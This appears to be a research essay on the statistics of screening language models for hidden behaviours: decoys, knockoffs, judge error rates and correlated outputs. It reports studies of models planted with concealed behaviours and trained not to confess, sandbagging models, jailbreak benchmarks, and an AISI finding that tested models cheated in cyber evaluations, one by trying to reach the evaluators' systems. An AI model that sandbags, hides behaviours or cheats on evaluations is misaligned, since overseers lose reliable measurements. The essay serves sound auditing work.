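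For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the control model appeared to confess in at most 1.5% of its answers at any point in training. The figure reached 16.5% for the other two, a secret wish for users to become attached to it and a bias towards self-promotion. The prompt pressed the model to name a goal, and it often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer.

Without careful matching, differences like these would make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose one in seven of the 200 behaviours were as easy to confess to falsely as those two, and all the decoys were like the other 12. About 29 absent behaviours would then win with high scores, and hardly any decoys would win with scores that high. If no decoys did, the screen would report all 29 false discoveries at an estimated FDR of 1/29, or 3.4%.

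The tester could pair "wants users to become attached" with an equally plausible decoy, such as "wants users to visit every day", but a plausible decoy may be partly true of the model. If one of the 2 winning decoys in the first example described something the model does, the estimate should have been 2/24, or 8.3%, and the tester could have reported all 24 behaviours. A partly true decoy makes the estimate too high, so the tester reports fewer findings but no additional false ones.

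It is also hard to confirm that a model lacks the behaviour chosen as a decoy. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The paper's ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, and only a large automated search had found prompts that triggered it. A tester who relied on ordinary prompts could have mistakenly chosen this behaviour as a decoy.

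Kane and colleagues use control behaviours much like decoys. They retrain a small, random share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour. They expect the model to learn the behaviour faster if it already has it in some hidden form. For Qwen, the controls were lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the automated search had found. When 5% of the parameters were retrained on false claims about running code, the model reached 64% of the score it got from full retraining, compared with 0% for both controls.

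That is a clear separation, but if all three behaviours had been absent and equally easy to learn, the code behaviour would still have come first one time in three. Behaviours also differ in how easy they are to learn. In another experiment, Kane and colleagues planted a different behaviour in each of five models. All five were slow to learn laziness (doing only part of a list of tasks), including the one that already had it. Measured this way, laziness would rank behind most decoys whether or not the model had it. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the method's false positive rate.

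The auditor's training can favour some decoys over others. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. With the add-on, two models that sandbagged claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, while AuditBench models that didn't sandbag claimed it in 15.8%. When the add-on wrongly reports a behaviour, that behaviour tends to come from its training examples, which included sandbagging. A decoy would therefore win too often if it resembled those examples and too rarely if it didn't.

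Decoys that look almost identical to the target can produce different numbers of false matches. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used false numbers to test a rule for grading replies to flawed problems. In one group of problems, an early version of the rule found the correct value in 78 of 186 replies. It also found a decoy value 2% lower in 10 replies, but never found one 2% higher. The final rules found at most one decoy value in any test, so the decoys were still useful for checking the grader.

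The tolerance adds a further complication. If it is 5%, a behaviour with a true rate of 5% counts as absent, but its decoy never occurs. Suppose the judge wrongly reports the decoy in 1% of runs and makes no mistakes about the target. With 80 runs of each, the target will be reported more often than the decoy about 91% of the time and less often about 3% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

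The tester could correct for this by marking each decoy run as a violation with probability 5%, whatever the judge decides. A behaviour exactly at the tolerance would then be as likely to have more recorded violations than its decoy as fewer, provided that the judge makes the same errors on both. Behaviours well below the tolerance would usually have fewer than their decoys, so the screen would be conservative but would find fewer failures.

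### Decoys that are false by construction

The closest published case is JANUS, a procedure from *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026). It looks for properties of a question, such as its length, that make a language model more likely to get it wrong. For each property, it computes the difference in error rate between questions with and without the property. It makes each decoy by copying a property and shuffling the copy's yes/no labels across the questions, rather than by inventing a new property. Any link between a decoy and the errors is due to chance, so nobody has to judge whether the decoy is plausible.

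If R of L real properties and D of K decoys pass a given cutoff, the estimated share of false discoveries among the R real properties is (L/K) × D / R. Real properties that pass a cutoff where this estimate is 10% or less go on to a second set of questions, where the difference must have the same sign as before and be at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues tried this on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties tested, five of which involved long chains. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks.

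The formula has no added 1, and Repantis and colleagues say that it does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate (FDR). They measured the consequences by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, which made any finding false. With a 10% target, the first stage reported something in 11.0% of the shuffles for the lookup questions and in 9.9% and 23.0% for the benchmarks. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported something in 4.6% to 6.6%. Because any finding was false, these percentages are also the FDRs.

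JANUS reported something in fewer shuffles when it had more decoys. On the benchmark with 41 properties, the share fell from 40.4% with 41 decoys to 22.6% with 100 and 9.8% with 1,000. The case with 41 decoys has one decoy per candidate, like the design for 200 behaviours, but lacks that design's added 1.

The second set of questions reduced the false reports to between 2.6% and 8.5%. But JANUS also misses many real patterns, because in simulations at these sample sizes the difference had to be about 36 to 47 percentage points for it to confirm a real pattern 80% of the time. On the real data, Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% target selected the same six properties as JANUS and also found nothing on the benchmarks, so the decoys offered no advantage. Decoys are most useful where no valid p-value is available, but exact permutation tests could provide one for these properties.

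### Knockoffs for features inside a model

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the internal activity of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Enkhbayar ran a small model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and looked for autoencoder features that help predict whether a sentence is positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, too many to estimate how they all vary together from 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity. A regression on these features and their knockoffs then gave each one a score. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure selected 129 of the 512. This list exceeds the minimum length and can pass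 with up to 11 knockoff wins.

Enkhbayar does not know the joint distribution of the features, which the guarantee requires, and instead draws the knockoffs as if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution with the same averages and correlations. But features of this kind are often exactly zero, and one of the strongest discoveries was active on only 5% of inputs. A knockoff drawn this way is almost never exactly zero, so swapping it with the original would visibly change the data. The two are therefore not exchangeable, and it is unclear how far the actual FDR is from 10%.

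The preselection did not use the sentiment of the sentences, so it did not favour features that correlated with sentiment by chance. But the regression accounts only for the other 511 features, so a feature may have been selected only because it correlates with one that Enkhbayar discarded. The preselection also probably removed features that are important but rarely active, which would be a particular problem in a search for rare safety failures.

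There is also no ground truth for which of the 512 features carry information about sentiment, so nobody can count the false ones among the 129 selected. Enkhbayar points out that the selected features had knockoff scores 5.4 times the typical size of the rejected features' scores, but a gap is inevitable because the procedure selects features by that score. Enkhbayar also concludes that the remaining 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but some may have real effects that are too weak to pass.

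### Planted behaviours measure misses

AuditBench has a ground truth, but for a different kind of error. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

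The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and makes 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model for each set of tools. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another language model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models often reported faults they did not have.

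Success also depended heavily on the behaviour and the kind of training. Using only chat, the auditor found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest.

These figures estimate how often an auditor misses a behaviour that is present, but not how often it reports one that is absent, because wrong guesses are not penalised and AuditBench includes no audits of a clean model. If the 10 guesses are all different, at least nine name something that nobody planted. Madras and colleagues tested an auditor based on this one, along with other methods, for false discoveries, but they used harmless behaviours, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English.

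Prasanna and colleagues audited a clean model, the original Llama. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the model's answers to 50 questions and asked it to describe the model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. Claude wrongly described a hidden behaviour in 92% of trials when the questions came with a prompt that forbade Llama to deny having goals, and in 51% and 47% with two less insistent prompts. The behaviour it described was usually a vague aim of keeping users engaged.

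A behaviour that nobody planted can still be real. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviours, and it found that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the training data. The team corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The other unplanned behaviours flagged in the scan appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new samples. A tester who counted every unplanted behaviour as a false finding would have wrongly dismissed the most important one, the models' habit of writing the user's next message.

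A screen needs both decoys and planted behaviours, because an auditor could avoid all decoy wins by reporting nothing, or find every planted behaviour by reporting everything. Suppose the decoys suggest that 2 of 20 reported behaviours are false, and the same screen finds half of the behaviours planted in test models. Then about 18 of the reported behaviours are real, and the screen probably missed about 18 more. This assumes that natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that natural ones may be harder to find, because the narrow training used to plant behaviours can leave unusually clear traces in a model.

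## What if the judge makes the errors?

Suppose a tester screens a model for a behaviour that it never shows. The judge reads 1,000 transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 10, as violations. The tolerance is 0.1%, which allows for 1 violation on average. The binomial test gives a p-value of about one in ten million for 10 violations, so the tester reports the behaviour with high confidence.

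Correcting for multiple tests does not help, because the correction assumes the p-values are valid. Suppose the battery covers 200 behaviours, the model has none of them, and the judge has the same 1% false-positive rate on each. With the Bonferroni correction, a behaviour is reported if the judge flags at least 7 violations, and about 174 of the 200 behaviours reach that number. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, reports about 199. All these findings are false, so the actual false discovery rate is 100%.

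More data makes the problem worse. In 10,000 transcripts, the judge reports about 100 violations where the tolerance allows 10, and the p-value falls below 10⁻⁶⁰. If the tester reruns the model, the same judge will flag about 1% of the new transcripts too, which will look like a successful replication.

A 1% error rate would be good for a judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Its panel of judge models wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones.

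### Correcting the observed rate

A tester who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it. Let θ be the true violation rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of clean transcripts it flags). On average,

observed rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

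θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

If a judge with a false-positive rate (f) of 1% and a sensitivity (s) of 80% flags 10 of 1,000 transcripts, the corrected rate is (0.010 − 0.010) / 0.79, or zero. If it flags 60, the corrected rate is 0.050 / 0.79, or 6.3%, slightly above the raw rate of 6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the two errors cancel at a true rate of 4.8%. Most behaviours in a safety battery should be rarer than that, so the raw rates will usually be too high.

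The same relation can correct a hypothesis test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the tolerance t into the rate at which the judge would flag transcripts from a model exactly at the tolerance:

t′ = f + (s − f) × t.

With a tolerance of 0.1%, t′ is 1.08%, and 10 flagged transcripts in 1,000 are unsurprising at that rate (p = 0.64). Feng and colleagues test the opposite null hypothesis, that the model fails too often, so rejecting it certifies the model as safe. The same conversion works for their test.

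In practice the tester has to estimate s and f from transcripts that people have labelled, and the test must allow for errors in those estimates. Suppose people label 200 clean transcripts and 50 with violations, and the judge flags 2 of the former and 40 of the latter. Feng and colleagues' formula for the standard error of the observed rate, for a model at the tolerance, is

SE = √[ t′(1 − t′)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ],

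where n is the number of transcripts the judge reads, m₁ the number of labelled violations and m₀ the number of labelled clean transcripts. For n = 1,000 the standard error is 0.78 percentage points. To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, the judge must flag more than 1.08% + 1.645 × 0.78%, or about 2.4%, which takes 24 transcripts. If the tester knew s and f exactly, 17 would be enough.

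More than 80% of the variance comes from the last term, the uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so having the judge read more transcripts helps little. Even if it read an unlimited number, it would have to flag more than 2.2% of them, which corresponds to a true rate of about 1.6%, or 16 times the tolerance. Only more labelled clean transcripts can lower this threshold substantially.

The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise when failures are rare. They suggest exact limits instead. For 2 false positives in 200, the exact 95% upper limit on f is 3.1%, about three times the estimate of 1%.

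### How many labels does a rare behaviour need?

If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, 1,000 transcripts contain about one violation. A judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate will, on average, flag 0.8 transcripts correctly and 10 wrongly, so more than 90% of the flagged transcripts are clean. For half of the flagged transcripts to be real violations, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

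Showing that a judge is this accurate takes many labels. If a judge makes no errors on m clean transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/m, the same bound as for runs that contain no violation. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean transcripts if the judge makes no errors, or about 4,700 if it makes one. A judge may also make more mistakes on some behaviours than on others, so the tester would need labels for each behaviour.

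Most studies have far fewer labels than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to find similar pairs among comments from different reviewers, and checked it on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs. The model correctly labelled 61 of the similar pairs but mislabelled 3 of the dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The study applies the Rogan-Gladen correction and sets the result to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. Its confidence intervals soundly account for uncertainty in both error rates by redrawing them at random. But with 3 errors in 94, the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%, so a similar check would be of little use for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

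A less laborious remedy is for people to read every transcript the judge flags and count only the violations they confirm. In the example with 200 absent behaviours, they would read about 2,000 transcripts for the whole battery, fewer than the labels needed to validate the judge on a single behaviour. If the readers don't confirm any false positives, their count can't exceed the true number of violations, so the binomial test with the original tolerance remains valid. The test loses power, however, because it doesn't count violations the judge misses. With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, people would have to read more than a third of all transcripts.

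*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, reduces its reliance on the judge in another way. It first counts the violations that can be verified mechanically and uses the judge only for the remaining transcripts. Because the judge flags too many of these, *ScopeBench* also calculates a corrected rate, but only as a secondary check. This is sensible because the error rates used in the correction come from a small pilot audit.

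Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. Jailbreak evaluations usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 independent responses is 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that for some attacks a single flagged response is very weak evidence of a real success, and that the success rates of several attacks fall considerably after correction for judge errors. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour.

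Error rates measured on one set of transcripts may also be wrong for another. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, the judges flagged 11.08% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Both figures are below the 37.9% of safe responses that the judges flagged in the labelled set. For the ordinary prompts, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible true rate of (0.111 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), or −59%. The judges must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark as a whole than in the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled set contained more borderline cases. The safest way to avoid this problem is to label a random sample of the transcripts in the screen.

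### Asking the same judge again

A tester could try to average out a judge's errors by having it read each transcript several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. Human labels showed which judgments were wrong.

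The repeated ratings were strongly correlated, because a judge that misread an answer once usually misread it again. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, then N ratings are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of an average. On the 150 answers from the easier of two question sets, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. However many ratings the tester collects, they are never worth more than 1/ρ. For the largest model with the benchmark's standard prompt, ρ was 0.72, so ten ratings were worth 1.34 and an unlimited number would be worth 1.39.

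Repeated ratings can even hide a judge's errors. Some statistical models estimate error rates without human labels, from how often the ratings of an item disagree. Zhang and Martinez fitted one that treats the ratings as independent, so a judge that consistently repeats its mistakes appears accurate. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate missed the value calculated from human labels. The statistical model also underestimated the judge's total error (the false-positive rate plus the miss rate) every time, typically by 31 percentage points.

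Zhang and Martinez's own model allows for the correlation. On the easier questions, its intervals contained the actual false-positive rate 90% of the time, but they were about twelve times as wide. The model works poorly when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and it cannot work when the judge does worse than chance.

### Asking other judges

One might expect judges from different companies to make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For two of the datasets, the judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

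On the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the same formula, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a tester would need human labels to know which judge was best. More complex ways of combining the votes made little difference.

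All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and in three of the most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

Correlated errors weaken a safety screen that reports a violation only if two judges agree. If each judge has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag a clean transcript in 1 of 10,000 cases on average. With an error correlation of 0.391, both will flag it in about 40 of 10,000. For every 1,000 clean transcripts, adding the second judge therefore reduces the expected number of false alarms from 10 to about 4, instead of to 0.1.

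Kohli's numbers may not apply exactly to safety transcripts. The items were short, people often disagreed about them, and a third of the sample came from the most disputed ones. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the correlation between judges, since the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The correlation may be higher or lower on long transcripts, and newer models may differ from those Kohli tested.

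### Putting human labels into the test

Researchers often run ordinary statistical tests on a judge's scores once the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the evalstats paper, shows why this is unsafe. Agreement is commonly measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In simulations where two groups did not differ, tests on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts could still find a difference about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect. For scores on a rating scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a precise judge's scores have little random noise, so tests can detect even a small bias towards one group.

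The paper also gives an example with real data, in which six language models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. The models' average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters. A test on the models' scores found a difference between the topics (p = 0.00019), but a test on human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

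Evalstats corrects for this with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the method takes the judge's average score over all items and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a random sample. Because this correction is itself an estimate, the method also widens the confidence interval, which would be too narrow if a researcher simply subtracted the estimated bias. With human scores for 30 essays per topic, the corrected test found no difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 different random samples of labelled essays, it found a difference 5.0% of the time, as it should at the 5% level.

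The judge's scores are still useful, since adding them made 30 human ratings per topic as informative as about 47 human ratings alone. The paper recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per group and warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same items used for the correction.

This approach suits average scores, such as those Anthropic reports for its battery, but is less useful for rare violations. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of transcripts, a random sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including it. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of transcripts, the sample has a 26% chance of containing a false positive. Most samples would therefore show perfect agreement and contain no errors on which to base a correction.

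### A monitor for cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a judge that AISI built to detect cheating in cybersecurity tests, such as attacking a computer outside the scope of the task. The judge, a language model, reads the full record of each test and decides whether the tested model cheated at any point. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases it misses by using examples of cheating that people had identified.

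Every model AISI screened in this way attempted to cheat at least sometimes. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some attempts. The rates are lower bounds only if the judge misses more cases than it wrongly flags, and AISI reports neither error rate. Known examples of cheating can reveal misses, but measuring false positives requires transcripts known to contain no cheating. If a model's detected rate is low, false positives could make up much of it.

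Some of the cheating is almost certainly real, and the main uncertainty is how often each model cheats. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the capability results it publishes.

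### Errors that fall equally on two groups

Geneticists face the same problem when they compare the DNA of patients and healthy controls, because laboratory equipment misreads some genetic variants. *Assessing the Impact of Differential Genotyping Errors on Rare Variant Tests* (Mayer-Jochimsen, Fast and Tintle, 2013) summarises the effects on tests of a single variant. Errors reduce power when they arise in the same way in both groups, and increase false positives when they differ between the groups.

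Errors that affect only one group can greatly increase false positives. *Impact of genotyping errors on the type I error rate* reports simulations of a test run at the 5% level on data with an average error rate of 8%. The test gave false positives 4.9% of the time when the errors affected both groups equally, and every time when they affected only the patients.

In a permutation test, the judge's errors also cancel if they are equally likely in both groups, but unequal errors can create a false difference between the groups, just as a hidden age difference between patients and controls can.

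A reference model can protect a safety screen in the same way. If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for both models, then on average

difference in observed rates = (s − f) × difference in true rates.

The judge's false positives no longer create a difference where there is none. With s = 80% and f = 1%, real differences look about a fifth smaller, which reduces power somewhat but produces no extra false findings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this holds only if the judge's error rates are equal for both systems. Otherwise, two equally safe systems can appear to differ.

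The judge's error rate may differ between the two models. Suppose neither model ever shows the behaviour, but the new one writes longer answers, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its transcripts and 0.3% of the old model's. With 1,000 transcripts each, that is about 10 false flags against 3, and a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value just under 0.05. With 10,000 each, the p-value would be close to zero. Comparing the same model's behaviour with and without the temptation does not necessarily avoid this problem. A judge may be more likely to flag an ordinary action if the transcript mentions that the model is about to be shut down.

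Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions whose correct answers were known, and another language model judged them. Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same estimated error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by such small differences, which greatly magnifies any mismatch between the models.

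Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

Geneticists reduce unequal errors between patients and controls by processing both groups' samples together where they can. The reporting standard *STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association Studies (STREGA)* recommends that researchers report their error rates and whether they processed all samples at once or in batches. For samples from different laboratories, *A Method to Address Differential Bias in Genotyping in Large-Scale Association Studies* (Plagnol, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to link the software's readings of the two groups while allowing for differences between them. A safety tester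 can similarly have one version of the judge score both models' transcripts in mixed order. Hiding the models' names prevents the judge from favouring a model by name, but not from reacting to a model's style.

The tester therefore also needs human labels for both models, to check whether the judge's error rates differ. Even if the check finds no clear difference, the corrected scores may be misleading. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed the two models. Their true scores were only 0.3 points apart, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

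## What does dependence between outputs do to a threshold?

Judges that repeat each other's mistakes are one example of dependence, but the tests also treat a model's responses as independent. Related prompts for the same behaviour tend to produce similar responses, so 80 runs are less informative than 80 independent ones and the p-value comes out too small. Tests of different behaviours also tend to err together when they share prompts, transcripts or a judge. Every p-value and the average number of false flags can then be correct, but the number of false flags in any one screen is very hard to predict.

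### Repeated runs and the design effect

Suppose a tester collects n responses, m to each prompt. Let σ² be the variance of a single response's score and ρ the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, and assume that responses to different prompts are independent. The total score for one prompt then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term mσ² is the variance the total would have if the m responses were independent. The rest comes from pairs of responses that rise and fall together. Adding up the prompts and dividing by n gives the variance of the average:

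Var = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the same one that applied to repeated ratings by one judge. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise average.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. Eight models answered 350 prompts under three sets of instructions, and a judge scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for how far they went to please the user. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15. The 8,830 responses are therefore worth about 1,716 independent ones, and confidence intervals calculated without accounting for this correlation are too narrow by a factor of √5.15, or about 2.3.

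Keough applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the audit's eight main tests, and all eight remained significant. But the procedure cannot correct p-values that are too small, so Keough also compared the three generations of Gemini models prompt by prompt. The p-value rose from about 10⁻⁶⁴ to about 10⁻⁵³, which did not change the conclusion. Dependence between outputs affects such comparisons less than it affects averages, because a prompt that invites flattery raises every generation's scores, so its effect partly cancels out of the difference between generations.

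When a tester compares one model with a fixed tolerance, nothing cancels. In the earlier test, 8 violations in 80 runs gave a p-value of 0.047. If those runs consist of 20 in each of four scenarios, with Keough's correlation of 0.171, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.171, or 4.2, so the 80 runs give about as much information as 19 independent runs. If violation rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution (a common choice for rates) with an average exactly at the 5% tolerance, 8 or more violations will occur by luck about 17% of the time. In the battery of 200 behaviours, the 190 absent ones would then produce about 32 false flags on average, instead of 9 or 10.

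Running each scenario more often hardly helps, because the effective sample size for k scenarios can never exceed k/ρ, which is 23 for four scenarios at this correlation. Beam's results for unauthorised persistence are even more extreme, with every violation in one of three scenarios. If Reflection AI dropped no audits, the correlation is about 0.9, and the effective sample size of the 60 audits is little more than three.

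### How many independent prompts are there?

Different prompts can also be related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems generated from templates. When one small model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

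The design effect alone predicts that using 10 templates instead of 100 multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, but the actual factor was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. A draw of 100 includes a large share of the benchmark's templates, so its score varies less than the formula predicts. After Qiu allowed for this, the predicted factor was 3.49, and the factor measured on questions not used to estimate the correlation was 3.52.

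The correlation varies greatly from one benchmark to another. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

High correlation within groups does not always cause error. In MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, problems with the same subject and difficulty had a correlation of 0.40. This made the score vary widely between draws when each draw took its problems from a random 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, but not when every draw had the same mix. Similarly, differences between scenarios in a safety battery are sampling error only if the tester is also making a claim about scenarios that were not tested.

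Safety prompts often come in groups of similar prompts because people write them around known weaknesses. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used a language model to measure how similar prompts are in meaning. They found clusters in all 15 benchmarks and benchmark subsets they examined, including harmful requests from HarmBench and attacks from Garak, a security testing tool. In four sets of Garak attacks, the total number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent prompts.

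Allowing for clusters can change which model looks safer. One set of attacks had a success rate of 31% on Mamba-2.8B and 21% on Pythia-2.8B, two small open models. When Llewellyn and colleagues gave each cluster equal weight, the rates were 26% and 24%. With human-labelled clusters, they were 20% and 23%, which made Mamba look safer. Part of the difference arises because an average over clusters measures something different from an average over prompts. If one vulnerability has 50 near-identical prompts and another has two, the tester has to decide whether the two vulnerabilities should count equally.

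### Flags that arrive together

Tests for different behaviours can be correlated even when every p-value is valid. Anthropic's judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so one odd batch of transcripts can raise many scores at once. A judge's overall assessment of a response may also affect every score it gives, which is called a halo effect. Keough's judge rated sycophancy and truthfulness in the same call, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.40. Keough acknowledges that the data cannot separate a halo effect from a real link between the two.

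If none of the 200 behaviours is present and the tester flags every p-value below 0.05, the average number of false flags is 200 × 0.05 = 10. As with correlated genes, correlation between the tests does not change this average. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.

If the test statistics instead follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, two given behaviours will both be flagged with probability 0.0071, compared with 0.0025 for independent tests. The correlation between two flags is then about 0.098. This looks harmless, but the design effect applies again, with the 200 behaviours in the role of responses to one prompt:

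variance = 200 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 199 × 0.098) ≈ 195.

The standard deviation is therefore about 14, and the typical screen looks quite different:

| False flags in a screen with nothing to find | Independent tests | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 14 |
| Median | 10 | 5 |
| Share of screens with none | 0.004% | 15% |
| Most that 95% of screens produce | 15 | 38 |

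A tester usually runs the screen once. If the tests are correlated, that screen will probably have fewer false flags than the average, but about one time in twenty it will have nearly 40. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, gives a general formula for the variance of the number of false flags, based on the correlations between the test statistics, and warns that the formula for independent tests is inadequate.

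Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) does not remove the problem of dependence between outputs. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* describes an extreme case, in which all the null hypotheses are true and all the p-values are identical. With 200 such tests and a target of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reports nothing 90% of the time and all 200 behaviours the other 10%. The FDR is exactly 10%, but whenever the procedure reports anything, all 200 findings are false.

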